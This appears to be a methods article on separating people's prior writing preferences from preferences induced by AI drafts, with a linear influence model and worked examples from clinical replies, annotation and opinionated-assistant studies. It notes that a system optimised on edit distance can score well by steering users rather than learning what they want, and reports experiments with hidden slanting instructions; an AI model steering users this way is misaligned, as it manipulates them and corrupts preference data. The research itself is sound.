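# Experimental designs for separating prior preferences from draft-induced preferences

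## What a draft can change and why edits alone do not show it

When an AI system drafts a text and a person edits it, the final text depends on both what the person wanted to write and what was in the draft. A doctor who would have answered a patient in two lines may send six because the draft had six. Experiments can separate these two influences, but a record of the edits can't, no matter how long it is.

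Separating prior preferences from draft-induced ones matters because developers treat edits as preference data, meaning records of human choices, ratings or edits that they use to train a model towards what people want. Here, a draft is any text that an AI system offers before or during writing, from a whole document to a suggestion at the cursor. The final text is whatever the person submits or sends. A feature is a measurable property of a text, such as its length, stance, formality or whether it includes a topic.

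### Edits as evidence of what people like

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents the usual reading of edits as a protocol. A person supplies a context, such as notes for an email, a language model writes a response, and the person edits it. The response is then scored by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns it into the edited version, where lower is better. Gao and colleagues assume that a latent preference, which the system cannot observe, drives all of the edits. Their algorithm, CIPHER, has a language model describe that preference in words (such as "bullet points") and retrieves the description when a similar context comes up. If the edit distance is below a set threshold, CIPHER skips this inference and stores the preference it used to write the draft as the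 user's own.

In tests, CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. GPT-4 played the user and edited any response that did not comply with a fixed preference. Because the draft could not alter that preference, the tests could not show what happens when a draft changes what its reader prefers.

Later systems treat edits in much the same way. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a language model describes the stylistic changes a user makes to emails, such as replacing "Best regards," with "Thanks,". The tool in *Promptile* (2026) suggests reusable prompt fragments, records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each one, and adjusts its later suggestions accordingly. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of algorithms that learn from edits.

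Edits call for caution because some add information that the drafting system never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 encounters from a product that drafts clinical notes, and estimated that over 45% of the notes clinicians had edited contained at least one change with no support in the system's inputs. A clinician may, for example, have added a laboratory result. Such an edit is evidence about the patient, and a model that learns to imitate it learns to invent results. Jeong and colleagues propose filtering the edits, but a filter does not cover the text that people left unchanged, which is often the larger part.

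### Why a passage survives

A person may leave a passage unchanged because they already wanted it, because changing it was not worth the effort, or because reading it made them want it.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these in its interviews. Nineteen people wrote about the effect of social media on society with an assistant that offered suggestions at the cursor. The researchers had prompted the assistant to take a side. Each participant then watched a replay of their session and explained their choices. One said they read each suggestion and accepted it if they agreed, and that judging a sentence took less effort than composing one. Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have occurred to them unprompted. A third had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but kept critical suggestions because they "weren't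 wrong".

People agree with far more sentences than they would ever write, so someone who says "I kept it because I agreed" may have had the thought beforehand or first met it in the draft. Asking people whether the draft influenced them does not help much either. Participants generally felt in full control because they could always delete what they had accepted.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found a sharper conflict between what people keep and what they say they want. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political propositions. An AI model then produced a paragraph for the same opinion, which the writers could edit until it reflected their view. They changed the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and in 63% they preferred it to their own. Readers who did not know the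 origin of the texts judged the AI-assisted ones more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and most writers said they would not want this. Saving effort can hardly explain the preference, because the writers had already finished a paragraph of their own. It may well explain why they made so few edits, because checking whether a fluent paragraph slightly misstates their view also takes work.

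### Prior and draft-induced preferences

Take one person, one task and one feature of the text. Let F(0) be the feature's value in the text the person would write with no draft, and let F(A) and F(B) be its values in the texts they would send after seeing draft A or draft B. Statisticians call these quantities potential outcomes. All three are well defined before the person starts, but only one occurs. For example, a doctor who has read draft A can no longer answer the same message as someone who has not.

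The prior preference, P, is F(0), the value the person would have chosen for this task had they seen no draft. If F(A) is the value they choose after seeing draft A, the effect of that draft is F(A) − F(0), and the effect of getting A in place of B is F(A) − F(B). A log of edits records the draft and F(A) but not F(0) or F(B), so the log alone is not enough to calculate either effect.

A draft-induced preference is one that a person holds, or appears to hold, because of the draft they saw. This definition deliberately includes both someone who keeps a long paragraph out of fatigue and someone whom the paragraph has persuaded. The two may send identical texts, and F(A) − F(0) may be the same for both. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the text, such as the opinions people hold afterwards. Bhat and colleagues review earlier experiments that found shifts in these opinions.

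A prior preference is not necessarily better than one formed on reading a draft, either. In 52% of the cases where the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues preferred the AI paragraph, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own attempt had. Writing from scratch introduces its own distortions, because it takes effort and a tired person stops early. P is a baseline for measuring the draft's effect. Whether a system ought to serve P or the preference the person formed on reading the draft is a separate question.

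### A working model of draft influence

A one-line model makes the designs comparable:

F = (1 − λ)P + λD

Here D is the value of the feature in the draft, F is its value in the final text, and λ (lambda) is the draft influence, or how much F changes for each unit of change in D. If λ = 0, F is the value the person would have chosen without the draft, and if λ = 1, F equals D. If λ = 0.25, F is a quarter of the way from the person's own choice to D.

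Subtracting D from both sides gives the size of the edit:

F − D = (1 − λ)(P − D)

The edit is a product of two unknowns, so it shrinks to nothing either when the draft already matches what the person wanted (P = D) or when the draft fully determines what they come to want (λ = 1). A system optimized only to reduce edit distance can therefore earn the same score by learning what people want or by writing drafts they are less inclined to change. People's satisfaction with their edits does not distinguish these cases either. Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) felt that their edited texts matched their personal style better than the original AI drafts did, which the model predicts whenever 0 ≤ λ < 1.

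The linear model is a simplification, because people may rely on a draft that is nearly right and discard one that is far off. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes 919 messages from 100 clinicians, who started from a blank reply in 42% of cases. A log of only edited drafts would omit those cases. For a feature that is either present or absent, such as a topic, the equation makes sense only for averages or probabilities. λ can also be negative, which means that the draft moves the person's text in the opposite direction. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed disliked a suggestion enough to argue the opposite.

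λ can also vary with the feature and the task, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) suggests. In that study, 47 participants wrote with and without an AI suggestion. With it, their texts came closer to the AI's in vocabulary, grammatical structure and sentiment, but not significantly closer in meaning. Most of the effect came from an analytical task in which the AI supplied a complete answer. In a creative task, where it supplied only a scaffold, only sentiment moved significantly closer. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which physicians kept the pleasantries of AI drafts and rewrote the substance, which would fit a high λ for tone and a low one for content.

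Differences between people are harder to interpret. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that people generally edited AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, but those with doctorates edited the AI abstracts substantially more. The draft may have influenced them less, or they may have wanted something further from it, since a larger P − D produces larger edits at the same λ. A contrast in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) is easier to interpret. Among people with a master's degree or more, disclosing that an abstract came from an AI was associated with 16.1% less restructuring and 18.8% more word substitution. The disclosure should not alter what a person would have written unaided, so the change more likely reflects how they treated the draft.

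### Two people with the same log

For example, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that AI drafts are generally longer than the replies clinicians write themselves, and that researchers often use message length and edit distance to describe how clinicians use the drafts.

Suppose Ruth and Omar each receive a 200-word draft and each send 160 words. Ruth wanted 160 words and cut the draft to that length, so her λ is 0. Omar wanted 120 words but stopped cutting halfway and sent the result, so his λ is 0.5 (0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 200 = 160). The table gives the length each would send under three conditions. The log contains only the middle column.

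| | No draft | 200-word draft | 100-word draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (P = 160, λ = 0) | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Omar (P = 120, λ = 0.5) | 120 | 160 | 110 |

A system that treats the final text as the preference will infer that Ruth and Omar both prefer 160-word messages. That is correct for Ruth but 40 words too long for Omar, who wanted 120. If Omar's λ were 0.9, he would send 192 words. An algorithm that used CIPHER's rule for minimal edits, with a tolerance of perhaps ten words, would then record the length of its own draft as his preference.

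Other people besides Ruth and Omar also fit the same draft and reply. Solving the model for the prior preference gives P = (F − λD)/(1 − λ), so each value of λ implies a different P. With a 200-word draft and a 160-word reply, the person originally wanted 150 words if λ = 0.2 and 100 words if λ = 0.6.

The same holds for real messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* prints a 103-word draft about a patient's knee and elbow and the 59-word reply the physician sent. The physician wanted 59 words if λ = 0, about 44 if λ = 0.25, and only 15 if λ = 0.5. A λ of 0.5 seems unlikely because a 15-word reply would be curt, and any λ above about 0.57 is impossible because it implies a reply of negative length. The draft and reply alone do not show which of the remaining values is correct.

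More data of the same kind might seem to help. If the system shortened its next draft to 160 words, Ruth would send it untouched and Omar would cut it to 140, and the log would begin to tell them apart. But this works only if each wants the same length every time, and people want longer replies to harder questions. The system, too, writes longer drafts for harder questions. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line through many log entries to predict F from D. If λ is constant, the slope of that line is

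λ + (1 − λ)β

where β is the slope of a similar line that predicts P from D. With λ = 0 and β = 0.5, the analyst finds a slope of 0.5: the drafts have no influence whatever, and merely anticipate in part what people want. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0 the slope is 0.5 again. A bigger log estimates the slope more precisely and leaves its two components as mixed as before.

The same difficulty affects a result from Bhat and colleagues, who fitted a line to logs of AI-assisted writing to predict how often a topic appeared in people's essays from how often it appeared in the suggestions. They rightly call this relationship a correlation, because the suggestions responded to what the writer had already typed. Someone whose essay was heading towards the topic of loneliness could expect to see more suggestions about it.

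### What four designs add to the log

A no-draft control randomly assigns some people to do the same task without a draft, which provides the average prior preference missing from the log. Draft variants that differ in a chosen feature and are randomly assigned show how much the final text changes when D changes but average P does not. A write-first protocol records a person's own version before they see the draft, which provides an estimate of P for that person and task. A within-user comparison compares texts the same person wrote with and without drafts, so stable differences between people do not affect the estimate of the draft's effect.

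## Experiments with a group that gets no draft

In the simplest experiment, a random half of the participants get a draft and the other half write unaided. The average preference expressed in the unaided texts estimates the average prior preference in both groups, because chance alone decides who gets a draft.

### What the average difference identifies

In the model F = (1 − λ)P + λD, suppose that everyone with a draft gets the same one. Write P̄ for the average prior preference. The average final text is then (1 − λ)P̄ + λD with the draft and P̄ without it, and subtracting the second from the first gives

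average difference = λ(D − P̄)

The experimenter knows D and can estimate P̄ from the no-draft control, so dividing the average difference by D − P̄ gives λ. If people write 100 words unaided and 130 words with a 200-word draft, λ is 0.3. If the draft were 130 words long, the same 30-word increase would make λ equal to 1. A study therefore can't measure draft influence from the increase in text length alone, because it also needs the length of the drafts.

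The division gives the average λ only if everyone has the same λ or if λ is unrelated to how far people start from the draft. Ruth and Omar, from the earlier example, average 140 words unaided and 160 words with the 200-word draft. The ratio is 20/60, or one third, but the average of their two λs (0 and 0.5) is one quarter. The ratio is too high because Omar, who is easier to influence, also wanted the shorter message and so had further to move. Researchers can't detect this from the experiment because they never observe the same person in both conditions.

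### When the average stays the same

The division fails altogether when the draft matches the average prior preference. Suppose half the writers want 100 words and half want 200, the draft has 150, and λ = 0.5. With the draft, the first half send 125 words and the second half send 175. The mean is 150 words with or without the draft, so a researcher who compares only means will conclude that the draft had no influence, although it changed every message by 25 words.

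The draft's influence shows in the spread, since the standard deviation is 50 words without the draft and 25 with it. When everyone receives the same draft and has the same λ (between 0 and 1), the standard deviation of the final texts is 1 − λ times that of the prior preferences, so in this case λ = 1 − 25/50 = 0.5. Researchers should therefore compare spreads as well as means. If the drafts differ from person to person, the calculation is harder because variation among the drafts also adds to the spread.

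Small effects on the spread are also hard to detect. With 50 people in each group and roughly normal lengths, a fall in the standard deviation from 50 to 25 words would be obvious. A fall from 50 to 45, which λ = 0.1 would produce, is smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 7 words).

Scores for real texts show a similar move towards the middle. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), researchers scored student essays before and after an AI model revised them. The average originality score rose from 1.00 to 1.72 for the 505 essays that started lowest, and fell from 2.86 to 2.05 for the 34 that started highest. Some of this change would probably have happened without the revision, because essays picked for their extreme scores tend to score nearer the middle the second time. Scoring a random set of essays twice without revising them would show how much.

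The choice of measure can also affect whether an experiment detects convergence. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares students who could use AI for an essay with a control group who could not. AI access raised the share of text that a detector classified as AI-generated by 22.2 percentage points, but the average similarity between essays in a group changed by only 0.003, compared with a control-group average of 0.788. Essays on the same question already share much of their content, so a measure of overall similarity may miss convergence in a single feature, such as stance or length. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) uses a finer measure, the diversity of ideas across writers, to compare groups with no AI, one general assistant or two specialised assistants.

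### A trial in which people chose how much to use the model

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Another model classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, than in the control group.

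The 68.9% figure compares the control group with only 27 of the 55 participants who had access to the model. The researchers classified the other 28 as light users because they said that the model had generated less than 40% of their text and the transcripts supported this. The researchers made this distinction because, in a pilot with eight participants, some people had used the model extensively while others barely used it or only asked it for information. In the main trial, 12 of the 55 refused to have the model generate their essay at all.

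Abdulhai and colleagues chose this rule before they analysed the results, so they could not have picked a cut-off that favoured their hypothesis. But people still sorted themselves into heavy and light users after the random assignment, so only the full 55 are comparable with the 45. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more inclined to have a model write the essay, and also more likely to write a neutral essay unaided. The control group includes such people too, but nobody knows which ones they are.

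For example, suppose that 30% of the control group wrote neutral essays and that the model changed nobody's stance. If 51% of the heavy users and 10% of the light users wrote neutral essays, the two groups together would still average 30%, and the 68.9% increase would appear without any draft influence. If instead the light users wrote neutral essays exactly as often as the control group, the increase across all 55 people would be about 34%, and self-selection could not explain it.

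Other evidence from the trial makes it hard to put everything down to selection. When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in a region with no essays from the control group. Since the control group includes people who would have been heavy users, selection alone should have left the heavy users' essays somewhere among the control essays. A two-dimensional map can exaggerate gaps, but it seems likely that the model changed what these people wrote. How far it changed their stance is less certain. (The researchers also had models revise finished essays from 2021, which avoids self-selection because every essay got the same treatment.)

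The instructions also differed between the groups. Participants without the model read that reviewers would check for AI-generated text and withhold payment from anyone who had used it, which may have encouraged them to sound personal. Those with the model read that they should think of it as a writing partner if they did not usually use one. Random assignment identifies the effect of all these differences together. It cannot identify λ here, because participants asked the model for different things, so the drafts depended on what each person already wanted.

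### Being offered a draft and using it

Comparing all 55 people with all 45, whatever they did with the model, would keep the protection of random assignment. The result, called the intention-to-treat effect, shows how access to drafts changes people's texts. It can be small even if drafts strongly influence the people who use them, because many others don't. This matters in medicine, where clinicians in live pilots seldom adopted AI drafts, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

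To estimate the effect on people who actually use a draft, researchers usually divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the two groups. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the intention-to-treat effect on the share of AI-generated text is the 22.2 points above, and the estimated effect on students who used the AI because they had access is 31.8 points. The ratio implies that access raised use by about 70 percentage points. The detector also flagged 6.6% of the control group's text as AI-generated. Some of those students may have used AI anyway, though false positives could also explain the figure.

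The division assumes that offering a draft changes what people write only if they use it. This is often doubtful with AI drafts, because people usually read a draft before deciding whether to use it. A doctor may read a draft, dislike it, and start from a blank reply, but still cover its points in the same order.

Suppose that 100 doctors see a draft and 58 use it. The draft adds 20 words to the replies of those 58 and 5 words to the replies of the other 42, who only read it. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.58 × 20 + 0.42 × 5 = 13.7 words. Dividing by 0.58 gives 23.6 words, which is too high for the 20-word effect on the 58 because it includes the change in the other 42 doctors' replies. If those 42 reacted against the draft and wrote 5 fewer words, the same calculation would give 16.4 words, which is too low.

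One solution is to count everyone who saw the draft as treated, whether or not they kept any of it. λ then also covers people who rejected the draft, which better fits the definition of draft influence. Another is to hide the draft behind a button, so that people can decline it unread. The estimate then applies only to those who would click. The 40% threshold in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues could not separate treated from untreated participants, because many light users had asked the model for information or criticism, and its answers may well have affected what they wrote.

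### Clinicians' replies to patients

Replies to patients' messages are a useful case because clinicians write many of them and the messaging systems record both the draft and the reply. In an early comparison in 2023, reported in *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and 100 simulated questions from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists first answered questions as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until the replies were clinically acceptable. Manual replies averaged 34 words, drafts 169 and edited replies 160.

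Taken at face value, these numbers give λ = (160 − 34)/(169 − 34) = 0.93 for length. Physicians also agreed more on what a reply should contain, with Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) rising from 0.10 to 0.52, as one would expect if a shared draft made their answers more similar. The drafts contained more education and self-management advice than the manual replies but less often included instructions to come in, and the edited replies resembled the drafts.

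I would be wrong to treat 0.93 as an estimate of λ, however.

The manual stage always came first, so practice and fatigue changed along with the presence of a draft. The task also changed. A doctor who answers "as normal" stops when the reply is good enough, while one who edits a draft until it is acceptable may have no reason to shorten a long draft. The doctors also had no patients waiting for these replies.

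The hospital study in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* has the opposite strengths. Its clinicians answered real patients and chose whether to start from the draft, which they did in 58% of replies. The table gives median word counts and groups the replies that started from a draft by how much of the draft's wording remained.

| How the clinician replied | Messages | Words in draft | Words sent |
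|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank reply | 390 | 49 | 34 |
| Started from the draft, under 10% match | 302 | 50 | 37 |
| Started from the draft, 10% match or more | 227 | 53 | 54 |

Treating the blank replies as a no-draft control, with 34 words as P̄, gives values of λ that mean little, because the rows are defined partly by how much of the draft survived, which is what λ is supposed to explain. For the replies in the bottom row, λ would be (54 − 34)/(53 − 34), or about 1.05, which would mean that clinicians overshot the draft. For those in the middle row, it would be 3/16, or about 0.19.

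The same table could arise if λ were 0 for everyone. Clinicians who wanted to send about 54 words would keep a 53-word draft because it was convenient, while those who wanted to send 34 would start from a blank reply. This is more plausible because neurologists started from a blank reply 5% of the time and oncologists 79% of the time, so comparing the rows partly compares the two specialties. The draft could also have influenced the blank replies, since clinicians saw it before choosing how to start. That could bias the estimate in the other direction, and the records don't show which bias is larger.

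Much of the early research on these drafts has similar limits. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* lists many surveys, before-and-after comparisons and other studies without random assignment. An exception is *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, in which researchers randomly assigned 25 of 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts immediately and the other 27 to receive them three weeks later. The second group served as a no-draft control during those three weeks.

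The median reply in the immediate group rose from 214 to 304 characters once the drafts arrived. In the delayed group it fell from 276 to 252 over the same period, then rose to 287 when that group got drafts too. The researchers analysed physicians by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the drafts, and estimated that access made replies 17.9% longer (95% confidence interval 10.1% to 26.2%). They also compared the volunteers with 70 colleagues who had not signed up, but this comparison was not randomised. The trial is good evidence that drafts lengthen replies. To calculate λ from the 17.9%, we would also need the average length of the drafts and of the replies the physicians would have written without them.

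### Annotation from scratch and from machine output

Linguists have used this kind of control for decades. Language software is trained and tested on collections of sentences in which annotators have labelled each word's part of speech and marked which other word it depends on. To save time, many projects have a program called a parser analyse the sentences first and ask annotators to correct its output, which serves as a draft.

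*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1993 experiment for the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of annotated text. Annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The Treebank's creators counted the higher agreement in favour of correction, but people who correct the same draft may agree because they left the same mistakes in it.

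To test this, Berzak and colleagues had five trained students annotate 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, they randomly assigned one student to annotate it from scratch and a second to review the result. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, and the fifth judged between the versions where they differed. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation.

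The first parser's output differed from the human-based version on 17.7% of words, counting both the link to another word and its label, but from the corrected version of its own output on only 10.8%. The earlier formula for the size of an edit gives λ = 1 − 10.8/17.7, or about 0.39. For the second parser λ is about 0.32, and for part-of-speech labels it is about 0.49 with either program. Berzak and colleagues report these figures as reductions in the parsers' apparent error rates, since testing a parser against its own corrected output would make it look more accurate than it is.

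These estimates may be somewhat high because a slip by someone working from scratch counts as a disagreement with the parser, even though nobody preferred it. Starting from a correct parse prevents such slips. The second student's review of the human version removed some of these errors, but probably not all.

Where the versions differed, the judges preferred the human-based one to the corrected parser output in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of label. So the annotators were not keeping the parser's answers simply because those were better than their own. But two people had worked on the human-based version and only one on the corrected parser output, which might explain part of the preference. The preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, where a student had approved a parser's answer that both the other parser and the human version contradicted.

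Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Four annotators worked on Czech sentences in two pairs. For each set of sentences, one pair annotated from scratch and the other corrected an accurate parser's output. The pairs swapped roles on the next set, and nobody annotated the same sentence twice. When annotators had no other aids, their accuracy on links and labels was 95.0% with the parser and 94.5% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Agreement on labels rose from a kappa of 0.96 without the parser to 0.99 with it. Over the whole experiment, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long.

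This resembles the example of the 150-word draft, because the average hardly changes while people become more alike. Mikulová and colleagues attribute the greater consistency to the parser's influence on the annotators' judgements, and they recommend using the parser because quality did not suffer. That is reasonable for their purpose, since a parser that is usually right saves work and the result can be checked against an agreed analysis of the sentences.

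Preferences offer no such check, so a later experiment on subjective labels is more relevant to them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people make over 7,000 judgements in tasks with several plausible answers, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and people followed them strongly enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate a language model, its measured performance went up. Training on those labels would create the same problem as training on edited drafts, since the data would partly repeat the model's own suggestions.

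### Whether a blank page is neutral

P is only a baseline, and it may fall short of what the person would ideally have sent, because writing from scratch takes effort and the person has no suggestions to work from. One physician in the San Diego trial of immediate and delayed drafts liked that the drafts added empathy without the physician having to spend time typing it. A terse unaided reply from this physician might reflect a lack of time more than a preference for terse replies.

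Suppose a doctor would like to send 80 words but, when typing from scratch, gives up at 50. With a 120-word draft, the doctor sends 85. The experiment gives λ = (85 − 50)/(120 − 50) = 0.5. The draft's pull is only (85 − 80)/(120 − 80) = 0.125 when measured from the doctor's preferred 80 words. Most of the 35-word increase comes from having any text to start from, and a different draft might have produced much of it.

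How much this matters depends on the task. Annotating from scratch took the Czech annotators far longer, but drafts did not save the clinicians much time. In the Dutch hospital, the median total time was 157 seconds for a blank reply and 153 seconds for one that kept a substantial part of the draft. With drafts, the San Diego physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they replied, and the time they spent replying did not change significantly. Reading and checking a draft is also work, though a blank reply may still take more thought, which these timings would not show.

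Ideas are harder to equalise than effort. Giving the control group extra time or pay would make the effort of writing less of a deterrent without suggesting any content. But when an oncologist's manual reply lacks the contingency plan that GPT-4 would have included, the oncologist may have thought it unnecessary or may not have thought of it. Giving the control group a short checklist of topics would help to distinguish these cases, although the checklist, like a draft, could influence what they write.

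Even a careful control group removes only the influence of today's draft. People who have read and edited AI text for years may have picked up its habits, and those habits are then part of their P for today's message. The blank page is still the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to offer drafts at all, because it is what people would otherwise start with. Measuring how much a draft's content matters requires giving both groups a draft.

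## Experiments that randomise the draft

Suppose that everyone gets a draft for the same task and chance decides whether it is draft A or draft B. In the model, people with draft A send (1 − λ)P̄ + λD(A) on average, and people with draft B send (1 − λ)P̄ + λD(B). Random assignment makes the average prior preference the same in both groups, so subtracting one average from the other removes it. That leaves

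λ = (average final text with A − average final text with B) / (D(A) − D(B))

The researcher needs to measure only the drafts and the final texts. If large groups of people like Ruth and Omar get the 200-word draft, they send 160 words on average. With the 100-word draft they average 135, because people like Ruth still send 160 and those like Omar send 110. The final texts differ by 25 words and the drafts by 100, so λ is 0.25, the true average of Ruth's 0 and Omar's 0.5. The comparison with a no-draft control gave one third because Omar started further from the draft than Ruth did. Here the drafts differ by 100 words for everyone, so it does not matter where each person started.

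Comparing two drafts also removes the effect of the effort of writing from scratch, since neither group starts with a blank page. Suppose a doctor would like to send 80 words but stops at 50 when writing unaided. The doctor sends 85 words when given a 120-word draft and 77.5 when given a 60-word draft. The drafts differ by 60 words and the sent messages by 7.5, so the draft's actual pull is 0.125, whereas comparing the 120-word draft with unaided writing gives 0.5.

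In exchange, the researcher learns nothing direct about what people would have written unaided. Nor does the average separate the Ruths from the Omars, since each person sees one draft. (Finding the people who end at the same text under every variant takes further assumptions or repeated tasks.)

### The anchoring index

Psychologists have for decades used nearly the same ratio to measure anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether an unknown quantity was above or below a given number, the anchor, and then asked for their best estimate. Some people got a high anchor and others a low one. The anchoring index is the difference between the two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. If anchors of 100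 and 500 metres lead to median estimates of 150 and 350, the index is 200/400, or 0.5.

λ is an anchoring index for text, with one important difference. Someone who has considered an anchor must still come up with a number, while someone who has received a draft can send it as it stands. λ therefore includes plain inertia as well as any change in what the person thinks.

Jacowitz and Kahneman also had a group that saw no anchor, and they placed their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. Researchers who randomise drafts must also choose how far apart to set the drafts' lengths. If message lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words and each group has 100 people, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 7 words. With drafts 20 words apart, the standard error of λ is 0.35, which is too imprecise to be of much use. With drafts 100 words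 apart, it is 0.07. But people may throw away a draft that is far too long, and λ would then describe their reaction to an implausible draft. Researchers can run a small pilot without drafts to find out which lengths people would find plausible, and they can add a third draft between the two extremes to check whether λ stays constant over the range.

### Assistants with opposite opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiment on opinionated writing assistants. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant whose suggestions favoured the view that social media is good, and 491 to write with one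 whose suggestions favoured the view that it is bad. Both assistants used GPT-3, with the slant set by instructions hidden from the writers. Whenever a writer paused, a suggested continuation appeared at the cursor, and the writer could accept it word by word.

A separate group of 500 judges labelled each sentence as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. The control group, who wrote alone, argued that it is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. People with the positive assistant were 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. Doubling the odds would raise 28% to about 44%, not to 57%.

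Jakesch and colleagues also scored each sentence as 1 (good), −1 (bad) or 0 (both or neither). Each assistant shifted the average score by about 0.29 relative to the control group, or half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). The writers' own attitudes, measured in a survey afterwards, shifted less (d of about 0.2). A later replication re-examined this result with its own attitude measures.

λ is best estimated by comparing the two assistants' users with each other, because comparing them with people who wrote alone mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of having any assistant. The two groups' average scores differed by about 0.58. If every suggestion had argued its assistant's intended side, the suggestions would have differed by 2 points, from −1 to 1, and λ would be about 0.29.

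The suggestions did not always argue the intended side, however. The judges also labelled a sample of them to test whether participants actually encountered the difference that the experimenter planned, which is called a manipulation check. Of the full-sentence suggestions, 86% supported the intended view and 8% were balanced. Of those that completed a sentence the writer had begun, only 62% supported the intended view and 19% argued both sides.

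The table converts these percentages into a difference in average slant, assuming they hold for both assistants. The lower end of each range is the difference if all the remaining suggestions argued the wrong side, and the upper end is the difference if they were all neutral.

| Suggestions | Difference in slant | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| As delivered, full sentences | 1.60 to 1.72 | 0.34 to 0.36 |
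| As delivered, completed sentences | 0.86 to 1.24 | 0.47 to 0.67 |

The answer for the whole experiment lies between the last two rows, depending on how many suggestions of each kind people saw. Using the planned difference would understate the assistants' influence.

The completed sentences were less slanted because the model continued whatever the writer had started. In early tests, when people argued strongly for one side, the suggestions followed them, so Jakesch and colleagues added a second hidden instruction to counteract this. This echoing does not invalidate the calculation, because the assistants were assigned at random. The assignment therefore explains both the difference in average slant between the two sets of suggestions and the difference between the two sets of posts. The division does assume that the assistants changed people's posts only through the slant of their suggestions.

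It also covers everyone who saw suggestions, including the roughly one quarter of users who accepted none. Leaving those people out would bring back self-selection, because people whose views matched the assistant's accepted more of its text.

### Did people accept the suggestions to save time?

Paid participants have a reason to finish quickly, so they may have accepted sentences they did not believe. To test this, Jakesch and colleagues grouped the posts by writing time. The average effect of an assistant was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.27) among those who took four to six minutes. They concluded that convenience contributed to the effect but could not explain all of it.

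The second half of that conclusion is sounder than the first. The assistant itself affects writing time, because accepting its sentences saves typing. In Bhat and colleagues' later, cleaned version of these logs, people who wrote alone took 269 seconds on average and people with an assistant took about 249. Heavy users of the suggestions would therefore tend to be among the fast writers, and the effect would be larger for fast writers than for slow ones even if haste had made nobody less careful.

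The same sorting probably makes 0.20 too low, if anything. People who agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text and may have finished sooner. The remaining slow writers would then tend to disagree with it, but their posts still moved towards its view. To find out how much convenience matters, researchers could also randomise the time, for example by requiring half of the participants to spend at least five minutes on the post.

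### Topics that the experiment did not randomise

An assistant can also influence which topics people raise. Bhat and colleagues studied this in a quantitative analysis that accompanied their interviews. They reused 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had published, so their results are a closer look at the same experiment, not a replication.

The researchers removed malformed logs and sessions with unusual writing or pause times. This cut the control group by 9%, from 507 to 462, and the two groups with assistants by 17%, from 999 to 829. The assistant can affect how long people write and pause, so removing people based on those times may make the groups less comparable than they were after random assignment. It is impossible to tell from the logs alone how much difference this made.

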